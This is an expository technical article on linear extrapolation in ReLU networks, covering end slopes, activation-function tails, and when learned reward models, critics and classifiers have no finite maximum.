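# Linear extrapolation in ReLU networks and where learned reward functions have their maxima

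## What is a ReLU network, and what does it mean to maximize one?

A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, is the function max(0, z). It leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A neural network built from thousands or billions of these units computes a function whose graph is made of flat pieces that meet at their edges. Many uses of machine learning involve searching for the input at which such a function is highest. A program that controls a robot looks for the action with the highest predicted reward, and the developers of a chatbot adjust it until its answers score well with a second network that imitates human judges. The highest point may lie far from all of the training examples, and some of these functions have no highest point.

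### Units, layers and flat pieces

A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a number (a weight), adds the products and one more number (the bias), and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the total. If that function is the ReLU, the output is ReLU(w·x + b), where x is the list of inputs, w the list of weights, and b the bias. A layer is a set of units that share the same inputs. In a network, each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs, and the last layer usually takes a weighted sum with no ReLU after it. Training adjusts the weights and biases step by step to lower a measure of error on a set of examples. After training, the weights and biases stay fixed, and the network is an ordinary function from inputs to outputs.

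Without the nonlinear step, a chain of weighted sums would reduce to a single weighted sum. Older networks mostly used sigmoid functions, S-shaped curves that flatten out toward a limit at both ends, whereas a ReLU's output has no upper limit. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the geometry of these networks, describes the ReLU as the most common choice today. Many language models instead use smooth relatives of the ReLU that differ noticeably from it only near zero.

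Two units are enough to show how the pieces arise. Take one input x and the network

f(x) = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 1).

Both units have weight 1. Their biases are 0 and −1, and the last layer multiplies their outputs by 1 and −2.

| x | ReLU(x) | ReLU(x − 1) | f(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | −1 |
| 10 | 10 | 9 | −8 |

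Below 0, both units output zero and f is level. Between 0 and 1, only ReLU(x) is active, meaning its output is positive, and f rises with slope 1. Above 1, the other unit contributes a slope of −2, so f falls with slope 1 − 2 = −1. The points 0 and 1, where the slope changes, are the kinks of f. They divide the inputs into three linear regions, sets of inputs on which the network has a constant slope.

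With two inputs, the kinks become lines that divide a plane, and with more inputs they become flat sheets in a higher-dimensional space. A survey by Huchette and colleagues gives the example of a layer of three units over a plane. Three lines divide a plane into at most seven regions, but three units have eight combinations of active and inactive, so at least one combination never occurs. Adding layers can increase the number of regions much faster. The survey also describes a zigzag network with four units in each layer, where each further layer applies the zigzag again and multiplies the number of pieces by four. Five such layers have twenty units in total and produce 1,024 pieces on the interval from 0 to 1.

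Mathematicians call functions of this kind continuous and piecewise linear. Strictly, they are piecewise affine, as *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) notes, since each piece may have a constant term as well as a slope. Every ReLU network computes such a function, and for any such function there is a ReLU network that computes it. Whether a ReLU network has a peak therefore depends on its weights. If the −2 in f becomes −0.5, the slope above 1 is +0.5 and the function increases without bound.

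All these networks have a finite number of pieces. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) defines a piecewise affine function as one that is affine on each of a finite set of regions covering the input space, and includes networks with convolutional, residual and pooling layers. Moving in a fixed direction therefore eventually takes the input past the last kink, and from there on the output is a straight line.

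### Networks that people maximize

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect reward. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a thermostat. The state is the room's temperature, the possible actions are turning the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F. A sensible policy is to turn the heater on below 70°F.

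The designer of a thermostat can write down its reward as a formula, but nobody can do that for a helpful answer, so the developers of language models train a network, called the reward model, to score answers instead. People compare two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one, and the reward model assigns each response a score r. The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that a person prefers response A to response B with probability σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the sigmoid function. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Training minimizes −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), averaged over the comparisons. Reinforcement learning then shifts the language model, which acts as the policy, toward responses with high scores. For InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose training method later models followed, the reward model learned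 from about 33,000 prompts and the reinforcement learning stage used about 31,000.

This procedure uses only the differences between scores. Adding 100 to every score would change none of the predicted preferences, so the scale has no natural zero. The comparisons also cover only collected responses. The reward model still scores any other text, but that score depends on how the network extrapolates beyond its training data.

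A Q-function, also called a critic, estimates the total future reward from taking action a in state s, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ below 1 for each step of delay. In the thermostat's room at 65°F, neither action earns an immediate reward, but turning the heater on has the higher Q-value because it leads to a warm room. *Actor-Free Continuous Control via Structurally Maximizable Q-Functions* (Korkmaz, Bhuwania and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard training rule. For each recorded step, the target for Q(s, a) is the reward received plus γ times the highest Q-value available in the next state. If the reward is 1, γ is 0.9 and the highest next Q-value is 5, the target is 5.5, and training reduces the squared difference between the network's output and 5.5.

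This rule maximizes over actions, and so does the program when it uses the finished Q-function to pick the action with the highest value. With a handful of actions, a computer can evaluate them all and take the best. A continuous action, such as the torque on a robot's joint, has infinitely many possible values, so it is common to train a second network, the actor, to adjust its actions in the direction that raises the output of the Q-function, or critic. Korkmaz and colleagues point out that this kind of actor finds only locally best actions. If the critic's output is too high at an action nobody tried, it can attract the actor and also enter the training targets of earlier states.

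The third case is a classifier, which learns from labelled examples, such as photographs with the names of the animals in them, and computes one score per class. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by dividing each e^score by the sum of all of them, so scores of 3 and 0 for two classes become 95% and 5%. In ordinary use, the input is fixed and the classifier picks the class with the largest score. Testers and attackers instead choose a wrong class and search for an input that raises its score above that of the correct class. Huchette and colleagues made a small targeted change to a photograph of a Siberian husky that caused a standard image network to classify it as a wallaby.

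In each of these cases the search can lead to an out-of-distribution input, meaning one unlike those in the training data, such as static noise for a classifier of handwritten digits. The survey also describes a problem called the "optimizer's curse". Training makes a network accurate on average over inputs like those in the data, whereas an optimizer selects a single input because the output there is high. Rare overestimates hardly affect the average error, but the optimizer tends to select the inputs where they occur.

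### Reaching a maximum, and approaching a supremum

Maximizing a function means looking for an input that gives the highest output. The maximum has a height, which is that output, and a location, which is where it occurs. The maximum of f above has height 1 and is at x = 1. A function can also reach its maximum at many inputs. For example, −ReLU(x) equals its maximum, 0, at every x ≤ 0.

Some functions approach a value that they never reach. The sigmoid σ(z) is about 0.99995 at z = 10 and closer still to 1 at z = 20, but no input gives exactly 1. The sigmoid therefore has no maximum, but it has a supremum of 1, the smallest number that no output exceeds. An optimizer can always increase σ(z) slightly by increasing z. ReLU(x) grows without bound, so its supremum is infinite. In *Convex Optimization*, Boyd and Vandenberghe make the same distinction for minimization, which is maximization with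 the sign flipped. They define the optimal value separately from the optimal points, and a problem without a lower bound has the optimal value −∞ and no optimal point. Saying that a function "has its maximum at infinity" is shorthand for the case where the output keeps growing along some direction and no input is best.

The height and location of a maximum can also change independently. The function 2·f(x) + 10 has a maximum of 12, still at x = 1, while f(x − 3) still has a maximum of 1, but at x = 4. The location determines what an optimizer returns, which is an input such as an action or a piece of text. Multiplying a reward model's scores by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, doesn't change which response scores highest, so a remedy that only makes the scores smaller may not change what the optimizer finds.

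### A small example with a leftover slope

Suppose a designer wants x1 to equal 1 and has no use for any x2 other than 0. The designer trains a small network on examples, and the result is

g(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1) − 2·ReLU(x1 − 1) + 0.05·x2.

The x1 part is the function f again, which rises to a peak at 1 and then falls. The x2 part slopes gently upward. Because x2 = ReLU(x2) − ReLU(−x2), g is a ReLU network with one hidden layer (a layer before the last) of four units. The last layer multiplies their outputs by 1, −2, 0.05 and −0.05 and adds the results. The two units that handle x2 switch on and off at x2 = 0, but the slope in x2 is 0.05 on both sides, so g has kinks only along the lines x1 = 0 and x1 = 1.

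The slope in x2 is a mistake that is hard to detect from the training data. If x2 was never more than 0.1 from zero in the examples, the term 0.05·x2 changed the output by at most 0.005, while x1 changed it by whole units. Gradient descent, the standard training method, is also slow to correct the mistake, because it adjusts each first-layer weight in proportion to the input that the weight multiplies, and x2 is nearly always close to zero.

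Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, proved a strict version of this. They took a classifier with one hidden layer, trained only that layer's weights, and assumed data with exactly zero variation in ℓ of the d input directions. The weights along those ℓ directions then never move from their random starting values. At any input x that lies among the directions the data does cover, the slope of the network along the empty ones is, with probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16), no smaller than

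√(kℓ / 2md),

where m is the number of units and k the number active at x. With half of the units active and half of the directions empty, the bound is about 0.35, seven times the slope in g. Real data seldom has directions with exactly zero variation, and the theorem does not cover the nearly empty direction in g, where training does push the slope toward zero, only weakly. Nearly empty directions are common, though. In MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 784 pixels per image, Melamed and colleagues found that 153 directions account for 95% of the variance, which leaves 631 directions to share the remaining 5%.

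The sign of such a leftover slope comes from the random initialization, so the slope could as easily have been −0.05.

The output of g is 1 at the intended optimum, (1, 0), and 1.05 at (1, 1). Increasing x2 by one unit therefore raises the output only as much as increasing x1 by a twentieth of a unit, but near the data nothing in g penalizes increasing x2 further. *Of myths and moonshine* (Russell, 2014) describes the general hazard that a system whose objective depends on only some of its variables "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". The pull toward an extreme is more direct in g, because the learned objective does depend on x2, weakly and wrongly.

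A straight line that slopes upward has no maximum. Does an optimizer of a function like g therefore keep moving outward, stop at the edge of its allowed inputs, or stop at an interior kink such as x1 = 1?

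## What does a ReLU network output far from its training data?

An optimizer of g may move far from (1, 0), so the result depends on how g behaves there. A ray is the half-line of inputs that starts at some point and continues in one direction forever. Past the last kink on a ray, a ReLU network's output follows a straight line because of the shape of the network's linear regions. Evaluating a slightly altered network once gives the slope of that line.

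### Every ray ends in one linear region

The proof uses the facts that a ReLU network has finitely many linear regions and that each region is convex, which means that the straight segment between any two of its points stays inside it.

Inputs that activate the same hidden units form a region. A network with N hidden units has at most 2^N combinations of active and inactive units, so it has finitely many regions. Each first-layer unit is active on one side of a hyperplane w·x + b = 0 and inactive on the other, and each side is a half-space. Among inputs with the same first-layer combination, the first layer's outputs are weighted sums of x plus constants, and so is the total that reaches each second-layer unit. The boundary of a second-layer unit is therefore also flat within that group, and the same reasoning applies through the last layer. So each region is an intersection of N half-spaces,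 one for each hidden unit, and it is convex because half-spaces are convex and any intersection of convex sets is convex.

Hein and colleagues use these two properties to derive how the network behaves along a ray. If a ray left a region and later came back, it would have two points inside the region with a point outside between them, which convexity rules out. A ray can therefore visit each region only once, and because there are finitely many regions, it must eventually enter one that it never leaves. The network is affine there, so the output is a + s·t, where t measures how far along the ray the input is, and a and s are constants. Hein and colleagues state the result for rays that start at the origin, but the argument works from any starting point. They use it to show that a softmax classifier assigns almost all its probability to one class far out along nearly every ray.

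The ray from (−3, 0) in the direction (1, 0) crosses g's kink at x1 = 0 when t = 3 and its kink at x1 = 1 when t = 4. For all t > 4, the output falls by 1 per unit of t. This slope of −1 is the end slope of g in the direction (1, 0).

### Computing the end slope from the weights

The end slope in a direction d equals the output at d of the same network with all its biases set to zero. The reason is visible in a single unit, which outputs ReLU(t·(w·d) + b) at the input t·d. As t grows, the first term becomes so large that b hardly matters.

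For a whole network, call the original f and the copy without biases f₀. The proof has three steps.

1. The outputs of f and f₀ never differ by more than a fixed number C, whatever the input. *Towards Lower Bounds on the Depth of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) proves this layer by layer. In the first layer, the weighted sums of the two networks differ by exactly the biases. Applying the ReLU never enlarges a difference. The next layer's weights can stretch the difference by at most a fixed factor, and its biases add a fixed amount. Repeating this through all the layers gives a bound that depends on the weights and biases but not on x.
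2. Without biases, scaling the input scales the output. ReLU(t·z) = t·ReLU(z) for every positive t, and weighted sums behave in the same way, so f₀(t·d) = t·f₀(d).
3. It follows that f(t·d) lies within C of t·f₀(d). Dividing by t leaves an error of at most C/t, which shrinks to zero. Since f is eventually a straight line along the ray, the slope of that line must be f₀(d).

The slope of the output far along a ray does not depend on where the ray starts. For a ray that starts at x₀, the second step gives f₀(x₀ + t·d)/t = f₀(d + x₀/t), and x₀/t vanishes as t grows. The network's outputs along two parallel rays can therefore differ, but they eventually have the same slope. Ebrahim, Hussein and El-Kotory (2026), in *Where Does a Logistic Risk Model Fail?*, state the result for networks that also take maxima, as pooling layers do, and note that convex analysis calls d ↦ f₀(d) the recession function.

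Removing the biases from g gives

g₀(d1, d2) = ReLU(d1) − 2·ReLU(d1) + 0.05·d2 = −ReLU(d1) + 0.05·d2.

| Direction (d1, d2) | End slope of g |
|---|---|
| (1, 0) | −1 |
| (−1, 0) | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0.05 |
| (0, −1) | −0.05 |
| (1, 1) | −0.95 |
| (−1, 1) | 0.05 |
| (0.04, 1) | 0.01 |

The bound C is 2 here. At (10, 0), for example, g is −8 and g₀ is −10. The end slope is positive when d2 is positive and d1 is less than d2/20. These directions span about 93 degrees, so g eventually rises along roughly a quarter of all rays.

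The exceptional directions can be much rarer in networks with more inputs. Ebrahim and colleagues computed end slopes for a trained network with 18,273 parameters. Its input is a grid of 36 numbers that shows where a medical risk model makes errors, and its output should grow as the errors grow. The end slopes were between 1.08 and 2.20 for the error patterns they examined, and positive in all 250,000 random directions they tried. But a numerical search found that a fine checkerboard of alternating errors had an end slope of −0.281. The reverse can also happen, with a network falling in almost every direction. Random tests could easily miss the few directions in which it rises, while an optimizer searches for them.

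### How soon the line becomes straight

The end slope exists for any weights, trained or random, because it follows from the architecture, but the architecture doesn't determine how far away the last kink is. Adding a fifth unit to g, with the term −0.1·ReLU(x2 − 1000), leaves the function unchanged wherever x2 is below 1000 but changes its end slope in the direction (0, 1) from 0.05 to −0.05. No example near x2 = 0 could reveal the difference. Whether trained networks have such distant kinks depends on training.

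Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, answer this question for very wide networks using the neural tangent kernel, a formula for how much a training step on one input changes the network's output at another. The kernel stays fixed during training if the layers are infinitely wide, the random starting weights have a suitable scale and the training steps are infinitely small. The trained network then makes the same predictions as kernel regression, a classical method.

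In this setting, Xu and colleagues prove that the slope of a network with one hidden layer, trained on squared error, approaches a constant along every ray from the origin. The difference between the slope and that constant shrinks at least as fast as 1/t, where t is the distance from the origin. An infinitely wide network can have infinitely many kinks, so the finite-region argument does not cover this case.

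The rate depends on how far out the units' kinks lie. Along a ray in direction d, a unit with weights w and bias b has its kink at t = −b/(w·d), which is far away only if w·d is small compared with b. In this regime the individual weights stay close to their random starting values. If w·d and b are independent draws from the same normal distribution centred on zero, the share of units with a kink beyond t is about 1/(πt), or 3% beyond t = 10 and 0.3% beyond t = 100.

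Ordinary networks also become nearly linear soon after leaving the training data. Xu and colleagues trained networks with two or four layers on curved functions such as quadratics and cosines, in more than 2,000 combinations of data and training settings. For each trained network, they recorded 100 outputs along each of 5,000 random directions, starting at the edge of the training data, and fitted a straight line to the outputs in each direction. R², which is 1 for a perfect line, was above 0.99 in more than 96% of cases. A true parabola x², measured from the edge of the data to eleven times as far from the origin, would have an R² of about 0.96, so the networks' outputs were clearly straighter than the curves they had learned.

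Linear extrapolation is correct only if the target is also linear. Xu and colleagues prove that very wide networks learn a linear target everywhere, given enough examples, if the data include points in every direction from the origin. A cube of examples centred on the origin meets this condition. When they instead fixed one input at 0.1 in all the training examples, or allowed only positive values for some inputs, the errors outside the training data were much larger.

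A ReLU network can also extrapolate a target with kinks, provided the training data contain all of them. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra et al., 2026) notes that a network trained on |x| over an interval around zero extrapolates almost perfectly, whereas one trained on three teeth of a fifty-tooth sawtooth cannot predict the other forty-seven.

If the designer's examples run from below x1 = 0 to above x1 = 1, they contain both kinks of the x1 part of g, and its straight continuation is right. The examples of x2 include both positive and negative values. Xu and colleagues' condition concerns only directions, so data between −0.1 and 0.1 would satisfy it, and with a linear target and unlimited examples, the slope of 0.05 would disappear. But the theorem gives no guarantee here, because the designer's target peaks at x1 = 1 and so isn't linear, and the number of examples is finite.

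The theorem is also limited to inputs far from the origin. Kim (2025) found in *A Special Case of Quadratic Extrapolation Under the Neural Tangent Kernel* that the same wide networks extrapolate quadratically at unfamiliar inputs very close to the origin.

### Sigmoid and GELU networks

The activation function, the nonlinear step in each unit, determines how a network continues outside its data. *A Critical Assessment of PINNs and Operator Learning for Geotechnical Engineering* (2025) gives an example in which networks learn from two years of settlement in a layer of soil and then predict the next eight. Networks with ReLU, tanh and sigmoid units all matched the first two years to within 2 or 3 millimetres. For year 10, the ReLU network predicted about 290 mm of settlement, 190 mm too much. The tanh and sigmoid networks flattened out too early, but because settlement does slow down over time,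 their typical error from year 2 to year 10 was only 32 mm, against 104 mm for the ReLU network.

Rocha and colleagues made a similar comparison on x², which grows faster as x moves away from zero. They trained three networks, each with one hidden layer of 64 units, on x between −3 and 3. One used the GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU. The GELU is common in language models and is defined as GELU(z) = z·Φ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

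| Activation | One unit, far from zero | The trained network, far from the data |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | zero on one side, a straight line on the other | continues its last slope, roughly 6x − 9 on the right |
| Sigmoid | level on both sides | levels off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other |
| GELU | almost zero on one side, almost a straight line on the other | almost straight lines with slopes +5.50 on the right and −5.93 on the left |

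All three fit the training range closely but are wrong outside it. At x = 6, for instance, the target is 36 and the line 6x − 9 gives 27.

Far from the data, every unit in the sigmoid network is close to 0 or 1, so the output is close to a fixed sum of last-layer weights. Different units are close to 1 on the two sides, so the limits differ. Neither limit has much to do with the value of x² at the edge of the data, which is 9. Dakhmouche and Gorji prove in *Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?* (2025) that any network with one input and tanh or sigmoid units approaches a constant exponentially fast on each side.

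The GELU result is less obvious. Since one GELU unit grows on one side only, a GELU network might seem bound to grow on one side and level off on the other. But the side on which a unit grows depends on the sign of its input weight, and a network usually has weights of both signs. The simplest case is a pair of units with input weights 1 and −1:

GELU(x) + GELU(−x) = x·Φ(x) − x·Φ(−x) = x·(2Φ(x) − 1).

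For large positive x, 2Φ(x) − 1 is close to 1, so the sum is close to x. For large negative x, 2Φ(x) − 1 is close to −1, so the sum is close to −x. Far from zero, the two units together behave like |x| and grow on both sides.

The trained network had 34 units with positive input weights and 30 with negative ones. Only the units with positive input weights contribute to the slope on the far right, which is the sum of each unit's input weight times its output weight, or 5.50. The same sum over the other 30 units gives a slope of −5.93 on the far left, so the output also rises as x moves left. The network's output was about 1,100 at x = 200 and about 1,180 at x = −200, while the target is 40,000 at both points.

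Rocha and colleagues repeated the experiment with five widths from 4 to 128 units and three random starts for each. In 14 of the 15 networks, the output grew without bound on both sides. In the other network, which had the worst fit of those with its width, all the input weights ended up positive, so the output levelled off on the left. The function f from the first section is also level below 0, because both of its units have an input weight of 1.

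The end-slope formula also holds for GELU networks. GELU(z) never differs from ReLU(z) by more than about 0.17, so replacing one with the other adds only a bounded error at each layer, and the three-step proof still works with a larger C. A GELU network therefore approaches the same end slopes as a ReLU network with the same weights, although its output may never become exactly linear.

Rocha and colleagues limit their claim about unbounded growth to networks that have no normalization layers and whose output is not restricted to a range. The outputs of many image networks instead drift toward a constant on unfamiliar inputs.

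Choosing an activation that matches the target's shape helps extrapolation only in narrow cases. Xu and colleagues found that networks with the activation z² extrapolate a quadratic target well with one hidden layer but not with three, because each added layer doubles the degree of the polynomial. *Periodic Extrapolative Generalisation in Neural Networks* (Belcak and Wattenhofer, 2022) found that networks whose activations include a wave, such as x + sin²(ax), consistently failed to continue repeating signals.

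### Gated units can grow quadratically

Many recent language models use gated units, which multiply two weighted sums of the same input. The most common version is SwiGLU, a standard component of open models such as Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2, according to *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026). *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) defines one such unit, leaving out biases, as

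SwiGLU(x) = Swish(u·x) · (v·x), where Swish(z) = z·σ(z).

Here u and v are separate lists of weights, and σ is the sigmoid. σ(u·x) acts as a gate that is almost closed when u·x is very negative and opens wider as u·x grows. The Swish function, also called SiLU, is another smooth relative of the ReLU.

Now move along a ray from the origin, so that x = t·d. The two weighted sums become t·(u·d) and t·(v·d), and the output is

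t² · (u·d) · (v·d) · σ(t·(u·d)).

If u·d is negative, the sigmoid goes to zero exponentially fast, and so does the whole product. If u·d is positive, the sigmoid approaches 1, and the output grows like t² with coefficient (u·d)·(v·d). Biases or a different starting point add terms that grow at most linearly in t, so they don't change this.

A small leftover slope therefore has a much larger effect in a gated unit. If u·d = 1 and v·d = 0.05, the output is 5 at t = 10 and 500 at t = 100. The term 0.05·x2 in g reaches only 0.5 and 5 there.

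A layer adds up many such units with positive or negative output weights, so its output can curve upward or downward, or the quadratic terms can cancel. Without normalization, the growth compounds across successive gated layers. The second layer receives inputs that grow like t², so its outputs can grow like t⁴, and a third layer's can grow like t⁸. In practice, language models rescale the input to each gated layer. *How to build and train your recurrent-depth model* (2026) proves that a normalization layer before a SwiGLU layer puts a fixed limit on its steepness, which otherwise grows with the size of the input.

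Training data may do little to determine which kind of tail a gate should have. Ge, Yang and Nie (2026), in *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?*, replaced the Swish gate with one that rises to a peak and then decays to zero. Along a ray where u·d is not zero, a unit with this gate shrinks toward zero rather than growing quadratically. They trained small language models with each gate, at 9 million and 30 million parameters, and the losses on held-out text differed by about 0.1%. The new gate was slightly better at the smaller size and slightly worse at the larger one.

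The trained SwiGLU models still used the growing part of their gates. In the larger model, only 5% of the gate inputs were above 0.88, where the alternative gate peaks, but they accounted for 51% of the total squared gate output. Removing the positive part of the gates after training raised the loss from 3.55 to about 4.51.

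## When is the maximum at infinity?

Far along any ray, the output of a ReLU network is linear, but it can fall as well as rise. The maximum is therefore at infinity only if the output keeps rising along at least one ray.

### The criterion

Suppose the inputs are unbounded, so that an optimizer may go as far as it likes. As before, f₀ is the network f with its biases removed, and f₀(d) is the end slope in direction d. The criterion has two parts:

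- The network is bounded above exactly when no direction has a positive end slope.
- If it is bounded above, some input reaches the maximum.

If f₀(d) is positive for some d, the output along a ray in that direction is eventually a + s·t with s > 0, so it has no upper bound. This proves one half of the first part.

For the other half, suppose f₀(d) ≤ 0 for every direction d. The outputs of f and f₀ never differ by more than a fixed number C. Every nonzero input x is also a direction, so f₀(x) ≤ 0 and therefore f(x) ≤ C.

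The second part needs a separate argument because a bounded function can approach its supremum without reaching it, as the sigmoid does. A path can start at any input and stay in the closed linear region that contains it. If f is not constant on the region, the path moves in a direction in which f rises. Because f is bounded above, the path must hit a wall of the region. It then continues along the wall in a rising direction until it hits another wall, and so on. Each wall removes one dimension, so after at most n walls, where n is the input dimension, the path reaches a corner, edge or face on which f is constant. The output there is at least as high as at the start. A network has finitely many regions with finitely many faces, so there are finitely many such constant values, and the largest is the maximum.

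The function f from the first section, ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 1), has end slopes of −1 on the right and 0 on the left, so it is bounded above. It reaches its maximum of 1 at x = 1. The constant C is 2 for this function, so the upper bound from the proof is not tight.

An end slope of exactly zero doesn't make the maximum infinite, but it can allow inputs arbitrarily far from the origin to reach it. For example, −ReLU(x) reaches its maximum at every x ≤ 0, so an optimizer could return −1,000,000 as easily as −1. If all end slopes are negative, every input that reaches the maximum lies within some fixed distance of the origin.

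Only the first part of the criterion holds for smooth variants of the ReLU. The softplus function log(1 + e^x) is always within 0.7 of ReLU(x), so the argument with C still works. But −log(1 + e^x) approaches 0 as x decreases and never reaches it, so it has no maximum.

The function g fails the test because its end slope in the direction (0, 1) is 0.05. For any fixed x2, the output is highest at x1 = 1. At (1, x2) the output is 1 + 0.05·x2, which is 2 at x2 = 20 and 100 at x2 = 1,980. The output therefore grows without limit as x2 increases, even though it has a peak in x1.

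### How the data set the end slopes

Suppose a network has one input and the correct output is f, which rises to 1 at x = 1 and then falls. Training examples across the interval from 0 to 2 cover both the rise and the fall. A network that fits them has a slope near −1 at the right edge of the data, and if that slope continues, its maximum is near x = 1.

Now suppose the examples cover only the interval from 0 to 0.8. They all lie on the line y = x, and the simplest network that fits them is ReLU(x). Its end slope on the right is +1, so it has no maximum. At x = 10 it predicts 10, but the true value is −8.

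The examples do not force this outcome, because f also fits them perfectly. But Xu and colleagues found that trained networks become almost linear a short distance outside the training data, so training is unlikely to produce a kink at x = 1 that no example requires.

The range between these two cases is less safe than it looks. Suppose the examples run from x = 0 to x = 1 + δ, and a network continues along y = x past the peak at x = 1. At a distance u past the peak, it predicts 1 + u but the true value is 1 − u, so the error is 2u. The mean squared error over evenly spread examples is (4/3)·δ³/(1 + δ), which is small when δ is small.

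| Examples run from 0 to | Mean squared error from missing the fall |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 0.0012 |
| 1.5 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.67 |

Because of the cube, a few examples just beyond the peak do little to make the network learn the fall. If the labels contain random errors of about 0.1, which add 0.01 to the mean squared error, the fall is easy to miss in the second row.

With several inputs, the same question arises all along the edge of the data. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025), a paper on critics trained from recorded data, defines that edge as the boundary of the convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of the recorded actions. Points inside the hull are surrounded by examples. Outside it, a ReLU critic tends to keep rising or falling as it did at the boundary. In one test, the target was proportional to the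 distance from the centre of a plane, and the examples covered only a disc of radius 0.5. Outside the disc, plain ReLU networks gave what the paper calls catastrophic overestimates.

The paper's goal is a critic whose output flattens or falls from the edge of the hull outward. A critic that does this in every direction also meets the boundedness criterion. One of the paper's remedies adds artificial examples where data is missing, training the critic to give the lowest possible value at random actions, typically 100 to 1,000 times as far out as the allowed limit.

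The same remedy would work on g. Near the data, the slope in x2 causes a squared error of at most 0.000025. If the designer added one example at (0, 100) with the label 0, the output there would be 5 and the squared error 25, a million times larger. Removing the slope would then greatly reduce the training loss. Beyond x2 = 100, another kink could still turn the network upward again.

A ReLU network can also learn an interior maximum with correct end slopes from real data when the target is made of straight pieces and the data cover them. Xu and colleagues prove that a very wide network with one hidden layer learns a linear target exactly, everywhere, from only 2n examples, one at each end of n perpendicular axes. In their experiments, networks with suitable training settings also correctly extrapolated the sum of the absolute values of the inputs. With its sign flipped, that target peaks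 at the origin and falls in every direction.

### Why many inputs make a rising direction likely

A rough calculation shows how quickly the risk grows with the number of inputs. With n inputs there are n axes, and each axis has two ends. Suppose that the data say nothing about any of them, and that each end rises or falls by an independent, fair coin flip. The chance that none of them rises is then

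(1/2)^(2n) = 2^(−2n).

This is 1/4 for one input, 1/16 for two, and about one in a million for ten. The estimate is a heuristic, not a theorem about trained networks, and both its assumptions are wrong in important ways.

The slopes at the two ends of an axis are often not independent. A leftover slope such as the one in g continues straight through the data, so if it rises toward one end, it falls toward the other. The chance that neither end rises is then zero, not the 1/4 that independence would give. Leftover slopes also add up. The handwritten digits of MNIST have 631 nearly empty directions. If g had that many idle inputs like x2, each with a slope of 0.05 or −0.05, the steepest combination of them would have an end slope of 0.05·√631, or about 1.26.

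Slopes on different axes can be correlated as well, which works in the opposite direction. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, studied networks without biases whose weights are random draws from normal distributions. The output of such a network at d is an end slope, so their results describe the end slopes of untrained networks. They use a formula for the correlation between the outputs of one random ReLU unit at two inputs separated by an angle θ:

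(sin θ)/π + (1 − θ/π)·cos θ.

In a network with one hidden layer and random output weights, the correlation between the end slopes in two directions depends on the angle θ between them. It is 0 for opposite ends of an axis (θ = 180°) and 1/π, about 0.32, for ends of different axes (θ = 90°). In a very wide network, the end slopes jointly follow a normal distribution, and the chance that the function falls toward all 20 ends of ten axes is about 1 in 90. If the slopes were independent, it would be about one in a million.

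But the axes are only some of the directions. Consider

0.5·|x1 + x2| − |x1 − x2|,

which is a ReLU network, because |z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z). Its output is −0.5 at (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), so it falls at all four ends of the two axes. At (1, 1) the output is +1, so it rises along the diagonal. Examples that vary one input at a time would never reveal this. Missing combinations are common in practice, and Xu and colleagues give the example of an image collection in which camels appear only in deserts.

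The main theorem of Bartlett and colleagues applies to any direction d, on an axis or not, that is chosen before the network's random weights are drawn. If the network has a fixed number of layers and each is sufficiently wide, then with high probability a small change to d flips the sign of the output. The size of this change relative to d shrinks like 1/√n as the number of inputs n grows. So if the network falls in the direction d, it very probably rises in another direction close to d. This happens because the network is nearly linear around d, and a linear function with many inputs is usually close to zero compared with how steeply it can change. The theorem does not cover a direction chosen using the weights, such as the one in which the network falls most steeply. A nearly linear network also falls in the directions close to that one.

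Depth can reverse this. The same paper proves that in extremely deep random networks, the outputs at all directions are almost equal with probability at least 0.9. All the end slopes then have the same sign, and the chance that none is positive is close to one half. However, the theorem's conditions are far from practice, since ten inputs would require at least 1,000 layers of at least 10^80 units each.

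Training on data with good coverage changes the odds more than any of these correlations, because the ends that fall in the data are no longer equally likely to rise or fall. Suppose coverage is good enough that each end has only a 1% chance of rising, independently of the others. With ten inputs, the chance that no end rises is 0.99^20, or 82%. With 1,000 inputs, it is 0.99^2000, about two in a billion. As the number of inputs grows, coverage has to become nearly perfect to keep the maximum from being at infinity. The paper on critics makes a similar point about robots with many joints, where an upward trend along a single action dimension may be enough to select an unintended action.

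### How hard it is to check

Checking one direction takes a single evaluation of the bias-free network. Ebrahim and colleagues use this to decide whether their statistical test will detect a given pattern of errors in a medical risk model once there are enough patients. A positive end slope for that pattern guarantees that the test will detect it. Checking that no direction rises is a different problem, because there are infinitely many directions.

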